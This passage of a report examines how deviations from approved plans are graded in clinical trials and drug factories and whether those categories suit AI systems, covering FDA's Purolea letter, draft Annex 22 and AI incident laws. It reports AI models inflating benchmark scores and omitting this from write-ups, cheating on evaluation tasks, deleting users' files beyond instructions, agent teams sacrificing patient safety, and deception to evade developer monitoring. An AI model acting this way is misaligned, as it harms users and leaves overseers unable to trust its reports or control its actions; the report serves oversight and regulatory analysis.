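Taken at face value, these numbers mean company studies had about ninety times as many deviations per study as the rest. Part of the gap is probably real, since a student's dissertation may involve a single questionnaire and offer few chances to deviate from the protocol. But company trials also have monitors whose job is to find deviations, and much of the difference may come from this closer checking.

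Outside reviewers keep finding departures. Boston University (2026) reports that its quality reviews between 2017 and 2025 found an average of just over 1.5 deviations per review in areas such as consent, eligibility and safety monitoring. Applied Clinical Trials attributes about 30 per cent of FDA's inspection warning letters to failure to follow the trial plan, the most common reason. Neither figure shows how many of the departures the sites had already recorded.

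A rise in the number of serious breaches that sponsors report could likewise mean that trials are getting worse or that sponsors are getting better at recognising breaches. To estimate how many go unreported, a regulator would need to inspect trials at random and compare the breaches it found with those sponsors had reported.

### What published papers leave out

More information is lost when trials are written up as journal articles. *Failure to report protocol violations in clinical trials* (Sweetman and Doig, 2011) reviewed 80 trials published from May 2009, 20 from each of four leading medical journals. It looked for five types of preventable error: enrolling the wrong people, mistakes in random assignment, mistakes in giving the treatment, participants' failure to comply, and mistakes in collecting data. It counted a report as explicit only if the report gave both the type of error and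 its cause.

Of the 80 papers, 26 did not explicitly report any of the five types of departure, and no paper reported all five. Nearly half reported on participants' compliance, but only 9 per cent reported on errors in random assignment. Papers may cover compliance more often because noncompliance reflects less badly on the researchers, although it is also the most common problem.

Papers on larger and longer trials tended to report violations more completely. A reader could easily prefer the wrong trial when comparing a paper that mentions 40 violations with one that mentions none. Sweetman and Doig did not assume that a trial had no violations when its paper reported none, and they dropped their plan to study which kinds of trial had the most violations because too many papers gave no figures.

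A later review, *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials in patients with HIV*, gives an overall reporting rate of 28.7 per cent for the five types, close to the 29.8 per cent it gives for Sweetman and Doig's review. More than 80 per cent of the most recent papers reported participants' compliance, an improvement on earlier ones, but fewer than a quarter covered errors in enrolment, random assignment or treatment.

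Both reviews examined only the papers, so they can't show how many recorded deviations the papers omitted. A paper may not mention errors in random assignment because there weren't any. To find out, someone would have to compare the papers with the trials' deviation logs.

Journals' reporting standards cover some departures from protocol. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials, asks authors to describe all major changes made after the trial began, with the reason and the date. This covers a sponsor relaxing its entry criteria halfway through a trial, but doesn't clearly cover a site ignoring unchanged criteria for six patients.

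### What inspection figures show about factories

For manufacturing, inspection statistics are a poor substitute for deviation records. EMA's figures for 1995 to 2005 are two decades old, and they describe how inspectors graded factories, which may differ greatly from how factories graded their own deviations.

One deficiency can also cover any number of deviations. An inspector could reasonably report all of Catalent Indiana's unexplained deviations as a single finding about poor investigations, which would count the same in the statistics as a finding based on two bad files. Inspectorates tend to visit riskier factories more often, so a rise in findings about deviations or CAPA may partly reflect which factories inspectors visited.

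A company could learn more by taking 50 closed deviation files, removing the grades and asking several members of its quality unit to grade them again. If the reviewers regularly disagreed about whether a deviation was "major" or "minor", the company would know its written rules were too vague. It would also be a warning sign if the original grades tended to be lower than the new ones, because the people who assigned the original grades knew that a batch was waiting for release.

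### Reasons to grade down and reasons to over-report

A lower grade usually means less work. At Wittman Pharma, managers avoided a root-cause analysis by downgrading deviations to "minor". In a trial, a deviation that the sponsor doesn't consider important needn't be discussed in the study report, and a breach that isn't serious needn't be reported to the regulator. A high grade often brings delays, investigations and awkward questions for the people who choose it, while mostly benefiting patients, who will never hear about it.

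Investigators can also have reasons to report too much. Reporting a trivial event wastes some of the ethics board's time, but an investigator who fails to report a serious one may face an inspector, so it's safer to report when in doubt. Parida and colleagues found eight unnecessary deviation reports, filed because participants had withdrawn their consent or stopped coming.

Similarly, FDA worries that when sites count every lapse in good clinical practice as a protocol deviation, the extra reports can make the serious ones harder to notice.

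The FDA has proposed a common classification system as a remedy. *FDA proposes uniform system for classifying protocol deviations* (Eglovitch, 2025) describes draft guidance in which the agency argues that consistent standards make reports of deviations easier to interpret and more useful. The Association of Clinical Research Organizations, which represents contract research organisations, objected that the wording might give investigators too much responsibility for defining and reporting deviations, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

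The objection has some force, because the average pivotal trial now has 106 sites, and if each investigator decides what counts, the sponsor may receive 106 slightly different versions of the same category. A list of important deviations in the protocol, which FDA also wants, would reduce the problem but not remove it, because investigators would still have to recognise that an event belonged on the list.

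Outsourcing may also affect the totals. Getz reports that phase II and III trials run entirely by contractors averaged 64 per cent more deviations than those run by sponsors' own staff. Getz suggests that sponsors outsource harder trials and that contractors' trials involve more formal changes to the work. A contractor might also record more deviations to protect itself, since it can use a complete log to show the client that it was paying attention. The Tufts data can't show what explains the difference, partly because each company's team coded its own protocols.

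Over-reporting adds trivial events to the record and downgrading hides serious ones among them, so the two errors don't cancel each other out. A site's total could look normal even though its record contained far too many late visits and left out a dosing error.

### Software that labels deviations

Software could apply the same instructions to every deviation, and Roche tested this with the 309 cases its specialists had labelled. Zou and colleagues gave the text of each deviation to Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023, and asked whether the deviation concerned disease progression. Its output was yes, no or maybe, with an explanation.

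The researchers wanted the model to miss as few relevant deviations as possible, even if it raised many false alarms. With the instructions they preferred, it found 85 per cent of the relevant deviations at its best setting, but only about half of those it flagged were relevant. These percentages imply that it flagged about 88 relevant deviations and 90 irrelevant ones, and missed about 15 relevant ones.

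The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Adding more background and some worked examples raised the share of flags that were correct to about 70 per cent, but the model then found only about a third of the relevant deviations. Users therefore have to decide which error is worse before choosing the instructions. When people will check the results, missing a relevant case is usually worse than reading an irrelevant one.

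Zou and colleagues report that the model's labels differed from the final expert labels on about 30 per cent of the deviations. That isn't much better than answering "no" every time, which would have differed on 34 per cent and missed every relevant deviation. As with the rare critical grades, overall agreement hides the errors that matter most.

The test probably made the model look somewhat more precise than it would be in ordinary use. The test set included about 110 deviations chosen for containing words related to progression, so relevant cases were more common than in Roche's full database. Where relevant cases are rarer, a larger share of flags will usually be false.

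The model's clearest advantage was speed. It labelled the set in about two minutes, while the two specialists needed about one and a half working days in total. An earlier approach by other researchers had required 60,000 hand-labelled deviations. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so Llama 2's error rates are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

The experiment didn't test whether a model can grade severity. Whether a deviation concerns disease progression doesn't determine how serious it is, since one that does could be trivial and an unrelated one, such as an overdose, could be dangerous. The results therefore give no error rate for important deviations or serious breaches.

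Roche's quality staff remained responsible for the final decisions. A dashboard showed the model's labels alongside other information, including the investigator's assessments, side effects and doses, so that experts could examine the flagged cases. This arrangement protects well against false alarms, because a person can dismiss them, but less well against deviations the model missed, unless someone also reads a sample of the cases it didn't flag.

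## Rules that apply when an AI system does the work

At Roche, the language model only labelled deviations, and people made the final decisions. Other companies have begun to give AI systems work that GMP assigns to trained staff. Regulators have responded mostly to AI that writes documents or sorts products. They have published little about AI that carries out an approved plan, so a company using one must rely largely on older rules about software, contractors and delegation.

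### The Purolea letter

In April 2026, Purolea Cosmetics Lab of Livonia, Michigan, became the first drug maker that FDA had cited for improper reliance on AI in its GMP duties, according to the law firm DLA Piper's commentary *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). Purolea made homeopathic products, including some sold for shingles and genital herpes.

The warning letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), followed an inspection in October 2025. The company told investigators that it had used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to help it comply with FDA's rules. The agents had produced its product specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA objected to the company's failure to check whether these documents were accurate and met GMP, not to its use of agents to write them. It cited section 211.22(c),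 which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

The company had also sold its products without validating its manufacturing process. It told investigators that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. FDA gave this as an example of overreliance on AI.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of FDA's warning letter. If it starts again and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports an attorney's view that the letter doesn't mean FDA is against AI. The review requirement supports that view, since FDA probably wouldn't set conditions for a practice it meant to forbid.

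The letter provides little evidence about how AI performs in a well-run factory. Investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes or having its quality unit review the batch records. FDA would very probably have sent a warning letter even if a person had written every document.

### Writing an instruction and departing from it

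Purolea's AI agents wrote the factory's instructions, which is different from departing from them. Suppose an agent writes a master batch record that calls for five minutes of mixing when the cream needs 20. An operator who mixes for five minutes commits no deviation, but every batch will be badly mixed until someone notices the error. If the record correctly calls for 20 minutes and an AI system controlling the mixer stops it after five, that is an ordinary deviation, just as it would be if an operator had stopped it.

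Comparing the work with the document won't reveal mistakes in the document, so the quality unit has to catch them before approving it. This is presumably why FDA relied on the duty to review documents rather than the rule about deviations.

A careful human reviewer can find errors in what an AI agent has written, but can't tell that it left out a legal requirement, as happened with validation, without already knowing the rules. Purolea seems to have used AI partly because it lacked that knowledge. FDA's condition therefore works only if the person who clears the output could have done much of the work unaided.

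### What draft Annex 22 covers

In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S published draft general rules for AI as a six-page annex to the GMP guide, to be read alongside Annex 11, which covers computerised systems. *Annex 22* applies to AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models trained on data, and those models must be static and deterministic.

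A static model doesn't keep learning while the factory uses it. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. A camera system trained to recognise cracked vials could meet both conditions if the company freezes it after training and it always classifies the same picture the same way. Most language models, as companies ordinarily use them, aren't deterministic, because they select each word partly at random and can give different answers to the same question.

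The draft advises against using models that keep learning, or whose output can vary, in critical applications, and it names generative AI and large language models. Companies could still use these for less important work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output suits its purpose. A language model could probably be used to draft a training slide, but not to decide whether to reject a batch.

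Purolea's use of AI would be harder to classify. A master batch record surely affects product quality, which suggests that a European company couldn't use a language model to draft one. But if a qualified person checks every line before approving the record, the company could argue that the model affects quality only indirectly. FDA would accept the practice if a person cleared the record.

The consultant Brian Drapeau points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) that the word "agent" doesn't appear in the draft, so whether a company could use an agent depends on how it works. An agent built on a language model is generative, so under the draft it shouldn't run a dryer or a filling line. The draft therefore leaves little room for the AI executors that companies are most likely to want, and its detailed requirements were written for other systems.

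### Testing the model and watching the reviewer

For the models it allows, the draft would have a company settle most questions before testing. An expert in the process describes what the model is for and what inputs it will receive, including rare ones. The expert also sets the acceptance criteria, which should be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. For example, if human inspectors catch 95 of every 100 cracked vials, a camera that catches 93 would not meet the criteria.

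The company then tests the model on examples that were not used to develop it. These should cover the full range of cases expected in use, and there should be enough of them for reliable statistics. The model's developers should never have had access to them. Otherwise the test might measure how well the model has memorized particular vials rather than how well it will handle new ones.

The draft uses the word "deviation" for a departure from the approved test plan. If testers leave out 50 blurred photographs, they should document, investigate and fully justify the omission. The draft has no separate term for a model that goes wrong in use, but it asks companies to monitor the model's performance and check whether its inputs have drifted from those it was tested on. Any change to the model or the process around it should go through change control, so that someone decides whether to repeat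 the tests.

A company can do less testing if the model only advises a person who makes the decision. The company should then define that person's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency as it would for any manual task, and keep records of the reviews. If the process is critical and the model was lightly tested, the reviews may need to cover every output.

Reviewers who check every output can still miss a pattern of errors. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client's AI tool proposed risk grades for deviations, and the quality team approved each one. The grades looked plausible individually, but a later review of several months of them showed that one packaging site had never received anything above "medium", although some of its deviations should have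 been graded high. The tool had learned from a sterile factory's data and gave low grades to reports that lacked words such as "sterile". The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at a site whose data wasn't used to train it.

This is one consultant's account and gives no error rates, but the mechanism is simple and would also affect an AI executor. A supervisor who approves each of an AI system's dryer settings might never notice that the system always chooses the top of the permitted range.

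### Objections to excluding generative models

GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reports that many of those who commented on the draft thought it shouldn't ban particular technologies outright. They preferred rules based on what a model is used for and how the company controls it. Notes published by EMA (2026) show that industry made the same request at a February meeting between regulators and trade associations, asking for the option of using language models in critical work under a robust risk-based framework.

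Determinism is an imperfect proxy for safety. A deterministic camera that misses one kind of hairline crack will miss it every time. As Drapeau argues, factories already depend on things that vary, including tests that use living cells and, above all, people. GMP requires companies to train operators, give them procedures and check their work, but it doesn't require operators to behave identically every day.

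Drapeau also explains why the draft's controls would be hard to apply to language models, which is a fairly good reason to exclude these models. A company that buys access to a model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't show that the data didn't include its test cases. The draft also calls for evidence of which features led to a decision. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

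Similar problems affect two other controls. The draft suggests that a model could return "undecided" when its confidence is very low, but a language model can assign a high probability to a false statement. Companies are also supposed to detect unauthorised changes to a model, which is difficult if the supplier hosts the model and updates it without telling them.

Drapeau proposes testing a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task, and repeating the test if any of these changes. He compares this with a media fill, in which the operators and the filling line pass or fail together. A reviewer might have to find, under realistic time pressure, an invented reference or an unsupported claim about a deviation's cause. This is much better than a certificate in AI awareness. But he acknowledges that people still tend to trust automated output and may see only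 a finished document, with no reliable record of how the model produced it.

FDA has no equivalent of the annex. Drapeau contrasts the European approach with FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, which covers AI used to support regulatory decisions. The guidance proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use, instead of a rule on whether a whole class of models is acceptable.

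### Reconsidering the draft

EMA is now reconsidering the exclusion. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its manufacturing inspectors' group, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters had to decide whether to adjust the text. If they changed it, companies would consider a model's effect on patients and product quality, and how to reduce the risk, rather than whether the model is deterministic.

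The agency held a workshop on the question, with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed session for the drafters on 1 July. Its programme, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions about guardrails, which are controls that limit what a model can produce or do. EMA asked whether guardrails can reliably stop or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, and what should happen when they fail. It also asked whether any critical decisions are beyond what guardrails and human oversight, in any combination, can make acceptable. If so, part of the exclusion would remain, but it would depend on the decision instead of the type of model.

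Publication of the final annex has been delayed. At the February meeting, EMA reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the Commission a final text. By June, the *Final Minutes* (EMA, 2026) of a data steering group's meeting put publication in early 2027. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November, and no final version had been published by early December. The exclusion is therefore only a proposal, but it is the only published European position on generative AI in critical manufacturing.

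### Who answers for the software

Existing rules settle who is responsible when software causes a deviation. Under ICH E6(R3), sponsors and investigators remain ultimately responsible for work they delegate to others. The guideline also calls for the parties to document who is responsible for each computerised system, validate systems in proportion to the risk, and make sure the sponsor is told about defects.

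Suppose a trial site uses an AI system to book visits, and it books a patient's blood test for day 40 when the protocol requires one between days 25 and 31. If the patient has the test on day 40, the investigator has to document the deviation and the sponsor has to decide whether it is important, even though no member of staff chose the date. The AI system's supplier may owe the sponsor compensation under their contract, but the sponsor is still responsible to the regulator. EMA already applies this reasoning to simpler software, since its examples of serious breaches include a faulty drug-supply system that caused sites to hand out expired medicine.

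In a factory, the manufacturer is responsible. FDA told Purolea's owner that she was responsible for the quality of the company's drugs regardless of its agreements with a contract facility, because the agency regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer. That statement is about outside factories and laboratories, but it would be odd if a company could escape responsibility by giving the same work to software, which no inspector can question. Regulators at the February meeting took a similar view of AI more generally, saying that sponsors and applicants are ultimately responsible for compliance.

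A company therefore cannot defend itself by blaming its AI system, as Purolea found. But the company may be unable to find out why the system failed. If a supplier changes its model overnight and a dryer's settings shift the next morning, the manufacturer may see the deviation but not its cause. EMA asked its workshop experts what risks arise when the guardrails are outside the manufacturer's control, and how companies can keep track of changes in cloud-based systems. EMA expected to have a mature draft of a clinical-trial annex on computerised systems in late 2026.

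### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Laws written specifically for AI have their own severity thresholds. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity supply
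- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete, as it may be for serious breaches.

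The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This resembles holding a suspect batch, which also preserves evidence until someone can examine it.

An event is a serious incident only if harm or a breach of rights has already occurred. The "reasonable likelihood" in Article 73 concerns whether the AI system was the cause and doesn't extend the reporting duty to harm that might happen later. The Commission's 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led" to harm, but the final Act leaves out these near misses, however serious the harm could have been.

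Article 73 became applicable on 2 August 2026, but it has little practical effect yet because it covers only high-risk systems, and EU legislators have postponed the rules for those. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, gives the latest starting dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Medicines manufacturing isn't on the list of sensitive uses, so much of the AI in drug factories will probably stay outside Article 73 even then. Separately, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay since August 2025.

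### Critical safety incidents in California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A drug company that only uses such a model has no reporting duty under the law.

The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or injury. Another is a developer's loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such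 as a cyberattack.

The remaining kind can occur before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. If a model in ordinary use switched off its developer's monitoring and hid that it had done so, the developer might have to report it, but only if the episode showed that increase in risk.

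Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### Harm, risk and departure

Neither AI law works like the seven-day rule for serious breaches, which doesn't require actual harm.

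| | Serious breach (EU and UK trials) | Serious incident (EU AI Act, Article 73) | Critical safety incident (California SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must there be a departure from an approved plan or rule? | Yes | No, except that a breach of fundamental-rights obligations counts | No |
| Is a risk of harm enough? | Yes, if a significant effect is likely | No | Only where a model deceives its developer |
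| Who reports | Sponsor | Provider of the high-risk system | Frontier developer |
| Usual deadline | 7 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | None | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Legal force in December 2026 | In force | Applicable, but the high-risk rules it depends on are postponed | In force |

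Suppose an AI system calculates doses in a European trial and gives 40 participants twice the intended amount for a week, but nobody falls ill. The sponsor would have to report a serious breach within seven days because the dosing error was systematic. The system's provider would have nothing to report under Article 73, even if the system counted as high-risk and the postponed rules were in force. SB 53 wouldn't apply either, since nobody was injured and the model hadn't deceived its developer. If one participant had died from the overdose, Article 73 could apply, but the provider would have ten days to report the death, compared with the sponsor's seven for the dosing error.

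The AI laws can also apply when no one has departed from a plan. If an AI system manages part of an electricity grid exactly as its owner specified and still causes lasting damage to the supply, that could be a serious incident. Before calling something a serious breach, a sponsor would have to identify a rule or protocol that someone had not followed or, as in EMA's example of the wrong dosing instructions, a fault in the protocol itself.

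## Whether the severity categories carry over to AI executors

Under Article 73 and SB 53, nobody has to report a double dose that makes no one ill. A deviation scheme for AI executors (AI systems that carry out plans people have approved) would cover such a dose, because it would apply to departures from the plan whether or not they caused injury. No one seems to have proposed adopting the whole pharmaceutical scheme, but researchers have developed several severity scales for AI agents that resemble parts of it.

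### Severity scales for AI agents

The scale most like a factory's comes from *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026). It adapts four levels from MIL-STD-882E, an American military standard for system safety, and ties each to a response:

| Level | What the failure does | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Compromises the integrity of the whole process | Escalate immediately and halt automated processing |
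| Critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses significant findings | A person reviews the output before anyone relies on it |
| Marginal | Produces degraded but usable results | Periodic sampling and quality review |
| Negligible | Has minimal effect on operations | Handle automatically or defer |

As in a factory, the class determines how much work follows. But this scale measures damage to the operation, not to patients, and "critical" is its second-highest level. In the WHO and PIC/S classes, "critical" is the highest, so a drug company that also used either of those could easily confuse the two meanings.

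*AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating how mature an AI agent is, assigns severity before anything goes wrong. It rates each of its 40 capabilities as high, medium or low severity according to how much harm a weakness in it could cause. Nine of the capabilities can hold an agent below the level its score would otherwise earn. Under version 1.1.0, an agent could lack certain high-severity controls, such as limits on its permissions, without losing points. Version 1.2.0 corrected this.

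Other researchers grade errors afterwards. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a language model reads the record of an agent's run, scores each error from 0 to 10 and explains the score. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) covers harmful behaviour that no attacker provoked. It records how severe each behaviour was and whether the agent told the user, and treats reversibility separately. According to AINews, OpenAI has graded alerts about its own coding agents. In roughly five months, it reportedly rated about 1,000 conversations as moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level.

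*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) assigns a severity level to an AI research agent's plan before the agent acts. Level 3 plans must be discarded, level 2 plans need substantial revision, level 1 plans need small adjustments, and level 0 plans can go ahead. This is closer to a quality unit reviewing a batch record than to grading a deviation.

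Some of these works use "deviation" to mean different things. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) uses "Major Deviation" for medical advice that could directly cause severe harm, such as telling someone with life-threatening symptoms to book an outpatient appointment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "Deviation" for the lowest tier of losing control over an AI system. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) uses the word for any mismatch between what an add-on for an AI agent declares and what it does, and sorts these mismatches by kind and intent rather than severity.

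The method closest to CAPA is proposed in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), named after the meetings where hospital doctors review deaths and complications. The method describes each clinical AI failure by its trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action. In one example, an AI system recommends a medicine that interacts with the patient's other drugs. The mechanism is that the system detects the interaction but doesn't act on it, and the corrective action is an automatic interaction check plus review by a pharmacist.

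### The case for carrying the categories over

None of these works makes a full case for using the pharmaceutical classes, so one has to be inferred from how the classes work in trials and factories. Suppose a hospital has an AI system move its patient records to a new database over a weekend. The approved plan is to copy the records, check the copies against the originals and leave the old database untouched until Monday.

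The hospital can decide on Friday that skipping the comparison would be an important deviation and copying the departments in a different order would not. If it waits until Sunday night, the person deciding may be the one who promised to have the new system running by morning.

An example from AI testing shows how much such a decision can matter. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model sometimes cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, which is METR's standard rule, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, though that is too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably. An organisation without a rule already in place could have chosen whichever estimate it preferred.

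The hospital would also judge severity by potential effect. If the AI system deletes the old database early and the copy happens to be complete, no patient suffers, but the next copy may have gaps. Public lists of AI incidents are a poor source for such near misses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of events involving AI agents. In 92 of them, something went wrong without an attacker triggering it, and all but five of those caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that their collection can't show how often agents fail, but the near absence of harmless failures probably means that few people publicise them. An internal deviation log would be a better place to find them.

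Keeping such a log should be easier than in a clinic, because software can record every command as it runs. Someone other than the AI system that departed from the plan would then classify the departure. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026), which considers pharmaceutical deviation management as work for AI agents, describes a related rule for people, under which whoever investigates a deviation can't approve the resulting corrective and preventive action (CAPA).

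A narrow emergency exception would let the AI system stop copying if it found that the copying was corrupting the records, but it wouldn't let the system skip the comparison to finish by Monday.

### Plans that do not mark what matters

The hospital's plan works well because someone has thought about which steps are critical. People often give AI agents much less guidance. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude deleted an autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

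A trial protocol can mark its critical elements because they are part of the trial. But Baude's lecture notes were at risk from a request for new page numbers, which had little to do with their content, and hardly anyone making that request would think to add that the notes are critical.

The best reply is that standing rules can protect things that individual instructions don't mention. Factories have such rules as well as batch records, and an organisation could write similar ones for its AI systems. In *Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority*, Drapeau (2026) recommends that drug companies define an "authority envelope" for each agent, which specifies what it may observe, recommend, decide and execute, which actions need a person's approval, and when it must stop. Deleting a file without approval could then be a departure even if the day's task didn't mention deletion.

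But a standing rule can't specify how much a particular file matters, because that depends on the person. A folder of old notes may be rubbish or a year's work. The rule would have to treat permanently deleting any file as potentially important, so the AI would sometimes have to ask permission to delete rubbish.

### Judging an effect without stability data

When a medicine spends three days at 29°C, the company can look up stability data showing how it behaved after three months at 30°C. No comparable data exist for a deleted database, because the same command might remove a disposable test copy or a company's only customer records. The consequences depend on who was using the data and whether anyone kept a backup.

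Researchers who build severity scales for AI have run into this problem. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) uses four severity levels, each with its own expected response, and acknowledges that its scale doesn't measure only the amount of harm. The top level involves bias against a protected group, while the lower levels mostly involve loss of accuracy, so a model that responds differently at the top level may be reacting to the kind of harm rather than the amount.

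*The Loss of Control Playbook* separates how many people an event affects, and how badly, from how hard the event would be to stop. It then estimates both from economic damage. For the scenarios it plots, it uses the same estimate on both axes, so the second axis adds no information. A terrible event that is easy to stop would appear at the same point as a milder one that is very hard to stop if both caused the same economic damage.

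The assumption holds up better where an AI system works in a field with its own evidence. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* can treat it as a major deviation to tell a patient that surgery is unnecessary when it is clearly required to save a limb, because doctors already know what happens without it. The evidence is about the disease, so it applies whether a person or an AI system gave the advice. The same should be true of an AI system that sets doses or dryer temperatures.

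For other work, a company could be as cautious as it would be with an untested batch and give the departure a high grade until it knows more. It is also useful to consider whether the action can be undone, which people can often judge without knowing the consequences. For example, overwriting the only copy of a file is worse than overwriting one of three copies, whatever the file contains.

### Whether the executor's report is true

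Deviation systems rely heavily on staff noticing departures and describing them honestly. The strongest recent evidence against assuming that AI systems will do the same comes from the research group Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It describes a test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training AI models. The test compared their results with a recent method that people had devised and the models had never seen.

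Neither model came close. Struggling to make progress, both repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its final write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out.

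The write-ups also described the new methods in detail, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say these descriptions weren't directly untrue. A trial site's deviation report written this way could mislead an ethics board without containing a false sentence.

Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether the inflated results reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. This makes the pharmaceutical rules hard to apply, since regulators treat fraud differently from honest error. But falsification is serious mainly because it casts doubt on a person's other records, and this concern applies to AI models even if nobody can establish intent. Readers of these two write-ups have good reason to check the models' other write-ups.

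An AI system may also fail to notice that it has departed from its instructions. Cross describes a case from September 2026 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted about 48,000 project files after a user told it to change only a test copy. The computer had a directory junction, a link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one, and Claude misread where the test copy ended. If Claude had written an honest report at that moment, it might still have described the work as going to plan.

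But nobody has to rely on the AI system's own account. Jabil's other records revealed the interventions missing from its batch record, and Epoch AI's researchers found the repeated runs in the transcripts. In both cases, people compared a summary with a more detailed record. Companies can check an AI system's summary the same way, provided they keep the detailed record where the system can't alter it.

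That would still leave gaps. Drapeau points out that an ordinary audit trail records an agent's change to a field, but not necessarily what information the agent retrieved or left out beforehand. Reading full transcripts also takes time. Epoch AI's researchers had to check each of the models' results, and Owen and Bye argue that this undercuts the value of using AI for research at all.

### Who classifies the departure

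*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that having one agent check another's work, the obvious AI version of an independent quality unit, did not reliably make a team as safe as a single agent.

In one experiment, researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. The agents could not meet both goals, because the safety goal required catching at least 27 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient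 on average.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models studied, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with the two least capable models. Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

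Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to try to fix the dangerous results they found. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage.

Making one of the coders a safety lead with authority to change any file raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, averaged across models. The gain was about 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety document for everyone before dividing up the work.

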